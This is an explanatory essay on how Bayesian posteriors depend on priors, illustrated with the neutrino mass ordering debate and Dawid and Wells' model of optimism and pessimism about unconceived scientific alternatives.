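# How Bayesian conclusions depend on priors, and whether consistent optimism or pessimism can narrow the range

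## Priors, evidence and posteriors

Bayesian reasoning represents a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence. Credences obey the laws of probability and change as evidence comes in. The credence before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes's theorem determines how to get from the prior to the posterior but not which prior to start with, so two people can accept the same evidence, calculate correctly and still reach different posteriors. Prior sensitivity is how much a posterior changes when one defensible prior is replaced with another.

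In some fields the influence of priors is temporary. A drug trial can enrol more patients until the starting opinions hardly matter. But a theory about the early universe, or about particles too heavy for any accelerator, may get very little evidence in a working lifetime, and opinion about it can stay divided for decades. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) propose a way to narrow the range of opinion: someone who is optimistic or pessimistic about scientists' ability to find the right theories should be equally so towards every body of evidence. Most of the mathematics needed to judge that proposal follows from Bayes' theorem.

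### The theorem in two forms

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the ordinary form is

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior and P(H|E) the posterior. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. It is easy to mistake the likelihood for the posterior, and the two can lie far apart. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), 57 per cent of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, while only about 8 per cent of Americans of that age died.

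Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, illustrates Bayes's theorem with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine makes 5,000 a day, of which 1 per cent are defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, of which 3 per cent are defective. Someone picks a can opener at random from the day's output and finds that it is defective. The problem is to calculate the probability that the new machine made it.

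The prior is 5/6, the new machine's share of the output, and the likelihood is 1/100. P(E), the probability of drawing a defective can opener from either machine, is 5/6 × 1/100 plus 1/6 × 3/100, or 8/600. The posterior is 5/600 divided by 8/600, or 5/8. Counting the can openers gives the same result, since the new machine makes 50 of the day's 80 defective ones. The defect lowers the credence that the can opener came from the new machine from 0.83 to 0.63, because the old machine has a higher defect rate. The new machine is still the more likely source because it makes so many more can openers.

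The odds form compares two hypotheses directly:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds are on the left, and the prior odds are at the far right. The Bayes factor, between them, is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the same evidence. In the factory example, the prior odds are 5 to 1 for the new machine and the Bayes factor is 1/3, so the posterior odds are 5 to 3, which again gives a probability of 5/8. This method doesn't require calculating P(E).

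Statisticians sometimes use different words for the same Bayes factor. Trotta (2008), in *Bayes in the sky*, a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, calls a factor of about 3 weak evidence, 12 moderate and 150 strong. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, reproduces a scale on which 12 is strong and anything over 100 is extreme. Both scales derive from the work of the physicist Harold Jeffreys. The labels are conventions, so it is safer to look at the number.

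Splitting the posterior odds into prior odds and a likelihood ratio also helps to locate a disagreement. People can often agree on a likelihood, because the hypothesis logically implies the evidence or because they know how often such evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true. Any remaining disagreement must then come from their priors. But likelihoods can be hard to determine too. If the earth circles the sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift over the year. The best astronomers of the time saw no shift, but the stars might have been too far away for them to see it. Salmon observes that before Newton there seemed to be no reasonable way to say how probable it was, on Copernicus's theory, that astronomers would see no shift.

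### The denominator and the catch-all

Everyone in the factory knows that there are two machines. Science seldom supplies such a list, and this is where P(E) becomes troublesome. By the law of total probability it is a sum,

P(E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + P(E|H₂)P(H₂) + P(E|H₃)P(H₃) + …

with a term for every hypothesis that might be true, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Barnard (2015), in *The “catch-all” factor*, a reprint of remarks from a discussion published in 1962, put the difficulty to the statistician Leonard Savage: probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities, and nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

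The usual solution is to add a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the right theory is none of those yet proposed. The name comes from the philosopher Abner Shimony. For nineteenth-century optics, the hypotheses would be that light consists of particles, that it consists of waves, and that it consists of neither. The sum then covers every possibility, but one of its terms has no known value. Salmon argues that to say how probable the evidence is if every known theory is wrong, one would have to guess the future history of science.

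His example is David Brewster, who complained in 1831 that the wave theory could not explain why a gas blocks light of one precise colour but lets through the colours closest to it. Brewster's preferred particle theory could not explain it either. The dark lines this produces in the spectrum turned out to be part of the same problem as the stability of atoms, which helped to overturn classical physics two generations later. In hindsight, the catch-all was already a strong candidate in 1831, but no one could then have calculated a likelihood for it.

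An invented example shows how the catch-all affects the credence in a theory. Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.4, theory B 0.2 and the catch-all 0.4, and the evidence has probability 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B. The Bayes factor is 3, so the odds of A against B rise from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, regardless of the evidence's likelihood on the catch-all. But the credence in A does depend on that likelihood. If the likelihood is x, the credence is 0.36 / (0.42 + 0.4x), which means it rises from 0.4 to 0.86 if x is 0, but only to 0.44 if x is 1.

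Leaving the catch-all out altogether also gives 0.86. This is expected because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, a theory's posterior relative to the theories on the list is an upper bound on its absolute posterior. Evidence that makes a theory improbable relative to its known rivals therefore makes it improbable absolutely, but a theory that beats all its known rivals may still be improbable. In cosmology, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) likewise note in *Are We Typical?* that if the set of theories is incomplete, the probabilities they calculate are relative.

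One response, which Salmon recommends, is to stop asking for absolute credences, because scientists in mature fields choose between available theories and do not abandon an old one until they have a replacement. Trotta likewise finds "Newton's theory is false" useless as a competitor until somebody proposes a more specific theory. This works well as long as the question is which of two theories to prefer. But odds of 6 to 1 fit credences of 0.6 and 0.1 as well as credences of 0.006 and 0.001, and a physicist wondering whether to expect a discovery at all needs to know which. Answering that question requires at least a rough probability for the catch-all.

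### What "the prior" may refer to

Discussions of prior sensitivity use the one word for quantities that enter the calculation at different places.

A theory as a whole has a prior, the P(H) in the formulas above. Trotta reports that cosmologists comparing several models usually give each the same prior, so each of four models gets 1/4. The prior odds are then even, and the Bayes factor alone determines the posterior odds.

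A theory with free parameters needs a further prior inside it. A free parameter is a number that the theory leaves open for measurement to supply, such as the mass of a particle, and the parameter prior spreads probability over its possible values. The likelihood of the whole theory is then an average over those values:

P(E|M) = sum over all values v of P(E|v, M) × P(v|M)

Suppose that M allows a quantity to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and that a measurement places it between 3 and 4. The evidence had probability 1/10 under M. If M had allowed anything from 0 to 100, the same measurement would have had probability 1/100, and the Bayes factor for M against any fixed rival would be a tenth as large. The theory's best fit to the data is the same in both cases. For this reason Sprenger does not accept that switching to Bayes factors answers the charge of subjectivity. The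 priors of the two theories cancel out of the Bayes factor, but the priors over their parameters remain in it, and people can disagree about those too.

The catch-all also has a prior. Shimony wanted it fairly high on empirical grounds, because science is difficult and scientists have often had to choose between theories before anyone had conceived the eventual winner. Since all the priors must add up to one, a higher prior for the catch-all leaves less for the named theories. How much to reserve for explanations nobody has thought of is a separate judgement from how promising a particular theory looks. Dawid and Wells describe two imaginary physicists who give the same prior to supersymmetry, a theory that pairs every known particle with a partner not yet seen. The two physicists still reach different posteriors, because one thinks undiscovered explanations more probable than the other does.

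### When evidence is scarce

Priors matter less as informative data accumulate. Suppose two people have prior odds on a theory of 1 to 10 and 10 to 1. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 moves them to 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, so both now have a credence above 0.99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 moves them only to 1 to 5 and 20 to 1, or credences of 0.17 and 0.95. In the sense that matters to Bayesians, a theory is hard to test when no evidence with a large Bayes factor is expected.

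This can happen when observations are few. Hartle and Srednicki hold that the exact choice of priors is unimportant where identical trials can continue without limit, but that it can strongly influence the conclusion in cosmology, where data are hard to come by. It can also happen when observations cannot be repeated. There is only one observable universe, and Trotta points out that on the largest scales the sky offers only a small number of independent directions in which to measure the cosmic background radiation, so better instruments cannot reduce the error below a certain level.

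The decisive test may also be out of reach. The partner particles of supersymmetry could in principle have any mass up to the Planck scale, about 10¹⁸ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), while the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the most powerful accelerator yet built, collides protons at just under 14,000 GeV. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against partners light enough for the collider to produce, but not against heavier ones. Even plentiful data don't help in choosing between two theories that both imply them, because the Bayes factor is then exactly 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

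### Two attitudes to personal judgement

Scientists who use Bayes's theorem mostly try to keep their own hunches out of it. Dawid and Wells call this Bayesian data analysis and describe two methods that help. Analysts give generic priors to parameter values, such as equal probability across the range that known physics allows, and they compare theories, so that P(E) and its catch-all cancel. Generic priors work imperfectly. An even spread over a mass from 0 to 10 puts half the probability below 5, while an even spread over the square of that mass puts only a quarter there, and ignorance about the mass gives no reason to prefer either. Cosmologists still argue about which priors to use.

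Bayesian epistemology studies the personal judgements that data analysis tries to exclude. It aims to represent what a person believes about a theory's prospects and how evidence ought to change that belief, so it needs absolute credences and cannot drop the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Dawid and Wells place their own work in Bayesian epistemology, but they ask how probable it is that a theory is viable. A viable theory agrees with all data obtainable within a stated domain, such as all experiments below a certain energy, whether or not it is true without restriction.

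Salmon regards priors as estimates, based on experience, of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed, and would disallow a low prior that came from a hangover or from dislike of the theory's author. But on the view that Sprenger defends, evidence informs a prior without usually singling out one rational value for it. Suppose that two physicists know the record of their field equally well, but one gives a new theory a prior of 0.01 and the other 0.1. Evidence that multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 20 raises the first physicist's credence to 0.17 and the second's to 0.69. If neither has made a mistake, it is unclear what anyone may conclude about the theory.

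## How defensible priors lead to different posteriors

The two physicists with priors of 0.01 and 0.1 began with odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 11. People who agree on the likelihoods multiply their odds by the same Bayes factor, so the physicists' odds still differed by a factor of 11 after the evidence, and no other evidence would have changed that ratio.

### A constant gap in log odds

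Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor)

On this scale, each finding moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction, so the distance between any two people stays the same. The gap between their probabilities changes, but it closes only as both probabilities approach 0 or both approach 1, where even a large difference in odds makes little difference to the probability.

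Suppose a neutral physicist gives a hypothesis a prior of 0.5 and a sceptic gives it 0.01. Both accept the same evidence and likelihoods.

| Bayes factor of the evidence | Neutral physicist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Moderate evidence widens the gap between the two people's posteriors, which narrows only when the evidence is strong. With a Bayes factor of 10, one is nearly convinced and the other still thinks the hypothesis is improbable, although neither has ignored or misread any evidence.

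Evidence often comes in small pieces. If each finding has a Bayes factor of 3, the neutral physicist passes a credence of 0.95 after three findings, with odds of 27 to 1. The sceptic is at 0.88 after six and needs a seventh, which brings the odds to 2,187 to 99, or a credence of 0.96. In a field that produces one such finding every ten years, the sceptic would pass 0.95 forty years after the neutral physicist.

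That calculation also assumes that the findings are independent given the true hypothesis. Seven measurements with the same badly calibrated instrument may provide little more evidence than one. A person who starts with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 stays there, because no finite Bayes factor can move odds of zero or infinity.

### Merging of opinions

The usual reason for expecting such disagreements to fade is a theorem from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 paper, *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. It applies to two people who assign probabilities to all possible endless sequences of observations and agree on which events have probability zero. If they see the same observations one by one and update by Bayes's theorem, each must assign probability 1 to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event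 shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

The condition is fairly mild in simple cases. Two people with different opinions about a coin's bias satisfy it if both spread their probability smoothly over all values between 0 and 1. After enough tosses, they make nearly the same forecasts.

But the theorem doesn't specify how quickly opinions converge. For any finite body of evidence, someone can choose a prior above zero that is low enough to leave the disagreement as wide as before. For example, the sceptic in the table could have started at one in a million. The theorem also covers only forecasts of observations, so it gives no reason to expect agreement about two theories that imply all the same observations.

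The guarantee that opinions will merge doesn't cover unlisted hypotheses either. Each person is certain of merging only under their own prior, and neither prior includes definite forecasts from a theory nobody has thought of. If such a theory is true, the guarantee no longer holds, and the two people may never agree or may agree on something false. Adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't restore the guarantee, because a catch-all with no known likelihoods yields no forecasts.

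People who disagree on likelihoods may fail to meet the condition. One physicist might be certain that a detector gives a signal in 10 per cent of runs when there is nothing to detect, and another that the figure is 20 per cent. Assuming there is nothing to detect, the first gives probability 1 to a long-run rate of 10 per cent, and the second gives that rate probability 0. If the detector settles at 20 per cent, they can watch it for ever without converging, because the first will take the extra signals for a discovery while the second will see only the expected background.

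### Prior width and Bayes factors

So far the two people have shared a Bayes factor. They may not share one if the theories have free parameters, because the likelihood of such a theory is an average over a parameter prior. For a theory M with one free parameter, and data that pin the parameter down well inside the range of the prior, the average is roughly

P(E|M) ≈ (likelihood at the best-fitting value) × (width of the range that fits the data) / (width of the prior)

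The ratio of the two widths is often called the Occam factor, after the maxim to prefer simpler explanations. A prior ten times as wide spreads the theory's predictions ten times as thinly, and collecting more data does not undo this.

When the aim is instead to estimate the parameter, two analysts with different wide priors get nearly the same estimate, because each prior is almost level across the narrow range that fits the data and so its height cancels out. Their Bayes factors still differ by a factor of ten. Enough data may produce a Bayes factor so large that this difference hardly matters, but the gap in log odds is again constant.

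Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, a defence of fine-tuning arguments in particle physics, works through an example that goes back to Harold Jeffreys. A ball falls, and somebody measures the distance s it has travelled at four times t. One law is quadratic and the other adds a cubic term:

s = ut + ½at²

s = ut + ½at² + ct³

The cubic law can fit any data at least as well as the quadratic law, because the two are identical when c is zero. Fowlie gives c a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a width of 50 metres per second cubed. With this prior, the four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120.

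The third measurement contributes the most to the factor of 120. The first favours the quadratic law by a factor of only 1.2 and the second by 2.9, because both laws still make vague predictions. Those two measurements fix the quadratic law's two parameters fairly well, so it predicts the third sharply, while the cubic law still has an undetermined parameter and makes a broad prediction. The third measurement falls where the quadratic law predicted and contributes a factor of about 18. By the fourth, both laws predict fairly sharply, and the factor is about 2.

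Fowlie then changes the width of the prior on c. If the width is far below 1 metre per second cubed, the Bayes factor is close to 1, because a cubic law with a tiny c predicts almost the same thing as the quadratic law. The right width depends on what c represents. It should be very narrow if c represents a slow change in the strength of gravity, and wide if c represents the fluttering of a sheet of paper as it falls. The analyst cannot use the measurements to choose the width, because the prior has to express what the analyst knew before making them.

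The width can even reverse the result. Suppose that the data put c at three standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical size of the measurement error. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and r times as wide as the standard error, the Bayes factor for the quadratic law is

B = √(1 + r²) × exp[−4.5 × r² / (1 + r²)]

If r is 0.1, B is 0.96 and the data favour neither law. If r is 10, B is 0.12, which favours the cubic law by nearly 9 to 1. If r is 1,000, B is 11, which favours the quadratic law by 11 to 1. A conventional significance test ignores the prior, so it would reject c = 0 in all three cases. Statisticians call this kind of conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

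### Flat priors and the principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is one way to take the analyst's opinion out of the prior. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them, and it works well for a short list of symmetrical possibilities. Trotta uses it to explain the even chance of heads as a reflection of ignorance about how fast the coin spins and how it leaves the hand, rather than a physical property of the coin.

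A continuous quantity does not come with a list of alternatives. The principle then recommends a flat prior, but it does not determine whether the prior should be flat in a mass, say, or in its square. In general, if y is a function of x, the two densities are related by

p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

so a prior can be flat in both only if y is a linear function of x.

The differences are large when the possible values of the unknown quantity span several orders of magnitude. Suppose a mass lies between 0.001 and 1 electronvolt (eV), a unit physicists use for very light particles. A prior that is flat in the mass puts 90 per cent of the probability above 0.1 eV and less than 1 per cent below 0.01 eV. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the mass puts a third of the probability in each factor of ten.

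Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017) argue in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy* that the logarithmic prior expresses ignorance better in such cases, because a flat prior on the mass favours the highest order of magnitude. They compare the logarithmic prior with Benford's law, which says that in many collections of measurements, numbers beginning with 1 are nearly seven times as common as numbers beginning with 9. A logarithmic prior also keeps its form if someone changes the unit or uses the square of the mass.

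The logarithmic prior still needs a lower limit, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With a lower limit of 0.001 eV, a third of the probability lies above 0.1 eV. With 10⁻⁶ eV it is a sixth, and with 10⁻¹³ eV, which Simpson and colleagues cite as roughly the smallest viable neutrino mass, it is one thirteenth. When several masses are unknown, physicists must also choose whether to spread the probability evenly over the masses themselves or over their sum and differences. They have disagreed about this since 2017.

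### The neutrino mass ordering

Neutrinos are very light particles with three mass states. Experiments on neutrino oscillation, in which one type of neutrino changes into another in flight, measure the differences between the squares of the masses but not the masses themselves. States 1 and 2 are close in mass, and state 3 differs more from both. State 3 is the heaviest in the normal ordering and the lightest in the inverted ordering.

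The three neutrino masses must add up to at least about 0.06 eV in the normal ordering and 0.10 eV in the inverted one. Cosmologists can set an upper limit on the sum, because heavier neutrinos would have left matter less clumped. Which ordering is correct also affects the design of expensive experiments, because if neutrinos are their own antiparticles, the inverted ordering would make a rare nuclear decay much easier to detect.

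Simpson and colleagues assumed that all three neutrino masses come from one common distribution, bell-shaped in the logarithm of the mass, and averaged over many possible centres and widths. With a cosmological limit of 0.13 eV on the sum of the masses, they obtained odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. With only a loose laboratory limit of 6.9 eV, the odds were 2.6 to 1.

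Within days, Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017) replied in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* that the preference was "almost entirely driven by the adopted prior". If the common distribution is narrow, all three masses are nearly equal and either ordering fits. If it is wide, the masses tend to differ by large factors, which the normal ordering easily accommodates. The inverted ordering, however, requires the two heavier masses to lie within about 2 per cent of each other, which is improbable under a wide distribution. A tight cosmological limit on the sum of the masses rules out three nearly equal masses, leaving the wide distribution and its low probability for the inverted ordering.

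Schwetz and colleagues prefer priors that make the odds about even just before the cosmological data are included. Earlier analyses of that kind had found odds between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 in favor of the normal ordering. Schwetz and colleagues say the data that gave 3 to 1 would have given about 90 to 1 or more under the logarithmic prior. They grant that a logarithmic distribution has some appeal, given how widely the masses of other particles vary, but object that it mixes the question of the ordering with an opinion about how masses are distributed in nature.

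Both sides start from even odds, but at different stages. Simpson and colleagues want the odds to be even before any oscillation data, when the three masses are interchangeable. Their prior does make state 3 heavier than state 1 exactly half the time, but physicists label the states by the spacing of their masses, and that spacing is not symmetrical under this prior.

Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, measured how much various priors favour one mass ordering over the other by drawing sets of three masses from each prior. They counted a set as normal if the gap between the squares of the two largest masses was bigger than the gap between the squares of the two smallest, and as inverted otherwise. A prior flat in the mass produced normal sets 1.6 times as often as inverted ones, a prior flat in the logarithm of the mass 2.7 times as often, and a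 very wide bell curve in the logarithm 16 times as often. Priors on an overall mass scale and two separate differences produced both orderings equally often.

That test came in a second round of the dispute. In *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* (2022), Jimenez, Pena-Garay and colleagues repeated the calculation with tighter limits. Their group included all four researchers from the 2017 analysis. They used both the logarithmic prior of 2017 and a reference prior that Heavens and Sellentin had constructed to add as little information as possible to the oscillation measurements. They reported odds of more than 140 to 1 under both priors and called the evidence decisive. Gariazzo and colleagues tried five ways of assigning the prior and found no decisive evidence.

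Part of these odds comes from the oscillation experiments, not from priors on the masses. By 2022, the normal ordering fit their data somewhat better. Physicists express such a difference in fit as Δχ², and it multiplies the odds by e^(Δχ²/2). Jimenez and colleagues used a Δχ² of 7, which gives a factor of 33. The table shows this contribution separately, using the tightest cosmological limits in the 2022 analyses.

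| Source | Prior | Odds for normal ordering, without the oscillation preference | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, 2017 | Logarithmic, common distribution | 42 | – |
| Schwetz and colleagues, 2017 | Even odds before cosmology | 2 to 3 | – |
| Jimenez and colleagues, 2022 | Logarithmic, common distribution | 138 | 4,553 |
| Jimenez and colleagues, 2022 | Reference prior | 7.4 | 244 |
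| Gariazzo and colleagues, 2022 | Logarithmic, common distribution | about 175 | roughly 5,000 (3.7σ) |
| Gariazzo and colleagues, 2022 | Lightest mass and two differences | just above 5 | roughly 140 (2.7σ) |

Gariazzo and colleagues state their final results in standard deviations (σ). Converted back into odds, these results show that the two groups disagree little about the arithmetic, since at the cautious end both get odds somewhat above 100 to 1. Jimenez and colleagues use a scale that counts any odds above 100 to 1 as decisive, but Gariazzo and colleagues consider the same odds moderate evidence. They follow particle physicists, who normally wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

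The main disagreement is over the logarithmic prior, which makes the odds about 30 times higher for the same data. Jimenez and colleagues defend it on physical grounds, arguing that most models give all three masses a common origin, while priors that yield weaker odds treat the masses as products of different mechanisms. Gariazzo and colleagues answer that a preference for one ordering should come only from data. The logarithmic prior is a reasonable choice for a physicist who believes that the masses have a common origin and are widely spread. But someone without that belief has no reason to accept the extra factor of 30, and describing the full odds as evidence hides the fact that this factor comes from the prior.

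The choice of data also mattered. Leaving out the atmospheric neutrino data from Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan, reduces the oscillation factor from 33 to 3.7. According to Jimenez and colleagues, this lowers the odds under the reference prior from 244 to 23, though they saw no reason to leave the data out.

### The measurements in 2026

Cosmological limits have since become much tighter. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Evident*, combine observations of the cosmic microwave background with a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). They take the sum of the neutrino masses to be below 0.064 eV with 95 per cent probability. The inverted ordering requires at least 0.10 eV, whatever the lightest mass. They find odds against the inverted ordering of about 500 to 1 under the reference prior and 11,000 to 1 under the logarithmic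 one. Two other priors give odds between or close to these figures. Using logarithms multiplies the odds by about ten, while assuming a common distribution only doubles them.

The odds now exceed 100 to 1 under all four priors, but they depend heavily on the cosmological model. The limit on the masses loosens if dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, changes over time. In that case, Jimenez and colleagues report odds above 40 to 1 under the reference prior. They attribute a factor of about 21 to oscillation experiments, so cosmology contributes a factor of only about 2. (The oscillation factor should arguably be larger, because the Δχ² of 9.4 they cite corresponds to 110.) *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025), a study of DESI's first data release, likewise found that the data cannot distinguish the orderings if dark energy changes over time.

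The cosmological data also fit best with negative neutrino masses, which are impossible. The curve that Jimenez and colleagues fit to the data peaks at a total mass of −0.036 eV, and *Cosmological neutrino mass* (2025) obtains a negative best-fitting value for the lightest neutrino in both orderings. This could be a statistical fluctuation. But if it comes from an error in the data or in the standard cosmological model, some of the evidence against the inverted ordering may come from the same error.

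Oscillation experiments avoid both problems because they do not depend on cosmology or on a prior over the total mass. The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO) in southern China, which detects neutrinos from nuclear reactors, started taking data in August 2025, mainly to determine the ordering (Xinhua, *China's JUNO team releases first physics result about neutrino in Nature*, 2026). *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (Esteban, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) combined its early data with those of other experiments and found a Δχ² of 4.6 in favour of the normal ordering, or 9.4 with atmospheric neutrinos included. In September, *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (JUNO Collaboration, 2026) analysed 207 days of data together with results from accelerators and reported a Bayes factor of 10.18, which takes someone from even odds to a credence of 0.91.

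The likelihoods behind that figure are open to question. The method compares reactor and accelerator measurements of the larger difference in squared neutrino mass. These should differ by a few per cent, and which is larger depends on the ordering. Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, find that the combined data disfavour the inverted ordering at 1.9σ. But the two most precise accelerator experiments, NOvA in the United States and T2K in Japan, favour opposite orderings when each is combined with the reactor data.

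The values from NOvA and T2K differ by about 3.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. When Machado and Pinheiro shifted T2K's value to match NOvA's, the data from the two experiments and the reactors disfavoured the inverted ordering at 1.8σ. When they shifted NOvA's to match T2K's, the data disfavoured the normal ordering at 1.7σ. The accelerator measurements limit the precision of this comparison, so more data from JUNO would not take it much beyond 3σ.

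Atmospheric neutrinos provide stronger evidence. Many pass through the earth, where matter alters their oscillations differently in the two orderings. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (Jin, Argüelles and colleagues, 2026) excluded the inverted ordering at 3.3σ using combined data from three detectors. Adding JUNO's 207 days of data raised this to 3.9σ, still short of the usual standard for a discovery. The corresponding Δχ² of 15.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the normal ordering by about 1,900.

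A factor of 1,900 would nearly end the 2017 disagreement for anyone who accepts the analysis. Odds of 3 to 1 and 42 to 1 correspond to credences of 0.75 and 0.98. Multiplying both odds by 1,900 raises both credences above 0.999, although the odds still differ by a factor of 14.

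## Optimism and pessimism about theory building

The neutrino dispute had only two possible answers, but for most theories the alternatives also include the catch-all. Dawid and Wells start from how probable a person thinks it is that scientists have missed the right explanation. An optimist about theory building is fairly confident that scientists who have worked on a problem for a long time and think they understand it well have found most of the promising approaches. The optimist therefore gives a low probability to an unconceived alternative, a possible explanation that nobody has thought of yet. A pessimist doubts that scientists are so thorough and gives it a higher probability.

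Optimism in this sense is a judgement about scientists, not a hope that a theory is true. A physicist who would be delighted by the discovery of supersymmetry may still suspect that physicists have overlooked better ideas. This optimism also differs from optimism as a personality trait. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014) found that people who scored as optimists on a questionnaire behaved as if they had a higher prior for winning rewards. The difference disappeared in a second group with more evidence.

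An optimist about theory building need not have a high credence in any favourite theory. Suppose a physicist's favourite theory gives a probability of 0.001 to an observation that a known rival predicts. An optimist will readily switch to the rival, while a pessimist has more reason to think that the favourite is right and that something unknown explains the observation. Pessimism about theory building can still go with a lower credence in known theories. Dawid and Wells give their pessimist a slightly lower starting prior for known theories, which makes sense for someone who doubts that scientists are good at finding the right ones.

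### The cap on arguments from coincidence

The attitude enters the calculation through the likelihoods. Sometimes a known theory H fits an observation only if one of its parameters happens to lie in a very narrow range. Physicists call this fine-tuning, and many count it in favour of a rival that predicts the observation. Let e be the probability of the observation if H is viable and nothing further explains it. Let u be the probability that there is a further explanation, as yet unconceived, that would make the observation certain. The effective likelihood is then

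P(E|H) = e(1 − u) + u

The first term covers luck and the second covers the unconceived explanation. If a rival predicts the observation with certainty, the Bayes factor in its favour is 1 divided by this sum, so it cannot exceed 1/u, however small e is.

| Probability of an unconceived explanation (u) | Coincidence of 1 in 100 | Coincidence of 1 in 10,000 | Coincidence of 1 in 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
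| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |

Dawid and Wells think it seldom advisable, in a field that is making progress, to put the probability of an unknown explanation below 1 per cent. With u at 0.01, a coincidence of 1 in 10,000 favours the rival by 99 to 1, and one of 1 in 10¹⁶ favours it by 100 to 1. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.01 in the rival and 0.99 in H therefore ends up near 0.5 either way. Someone with the same starting credences who ruled out unconceived explanations would reach 0.99 in the rival after the smaller coincidence and near certainty after the larger one. The probability given to unconceived explanations therefore limits how far the argument can raise credence in the rival, however extreme the coincidence.

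The coincidence also affects what a person who keeps H should believe. If H is viable, the probability that an unconceived explanation exists rises from u to u / [e(1 − u) + u]. If u is 0.01 and the coincidence has a probability e of 1 in 10,000, it rises to 0.99, so this person should be almost sure that an explanation remains to be discovered.

This defence of H works only if the unconceived explanation is compatible with H. An explanation that contradicts H belongs in the catch-all and counts against H. Dawid and Wells can allow for compatible explanations because they ask only whether H is viable up to some energy. A deeper theory that applies at higher energies could explain the coincidence and leave H viable at lower ones.

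The probability u need not be the same for every coincidence. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Search for Low Energy Supersymmetry*, the slides of a talk, Dawid and Wells point out that a physicist may be able to think of mechanisms that would explain moderate fine-tuning but not extreme fine-tuning. If u is 0.2 for a coincidence of 1 in 10,000 and 0.01 for one of 1 in 10¹⁶, the Bayes factors are 5 and 100. The larger coincidence then provides a stronger argument, but only because the physicist considers an unknown explanation of it less probable.

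The cap also makes some disputes about e less important. *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) argues that a fine-tuning number depends on which parameters a physicist treats as fundamental, on the prior over their values and on the convention for combining them. If u is 0.01, changing e from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸ has almost no effect on the Bayes factor, but changing e to 0.1 reduces it from 100 to about 9.

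The combined Bayes factor from several coincidences can exceed the cap on each. If two very improbable observations each have a u of 0.01, and their unconceived explanations are independent, the Bayes factors multiply to 10,000. But if a single unconceived explanation with probability 0.01 would account for both, together they favour the rival by only 100 to 1. Dawid and Wells assume that the unconceived explanations are independent of each other and of the theory. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it makes several coincidences look like stronger evidence than they would to someone who expects one deep explanation for all of them.

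### The historical case for pessimism

We cannot determine u from the observation H explains poorly, because an unconceived explanation would fit that observation perfectly. Evidence about u has to come from how research has gone, and the history of science is the longest record of that.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew a pessimistic conclusion from this record in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), where his main examples are Charles Darwin's, Francis Galton's and August Weismann's theories of heredity. The philosopher Mizrahi sets out the argument in three steps. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time. Present scientists are therefore failing in the same way. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference, which means accepting a theory because its known rivals have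 failed.

The pessimistic induction is an older argument that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. Its opponents can reply that today's theories have much better support. Stanford's argument is instead about theorists, whose imagination has not obviously improved. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, finds Stanford's argument richer than the pessimistic induction because it also explains why science falls short when it does.

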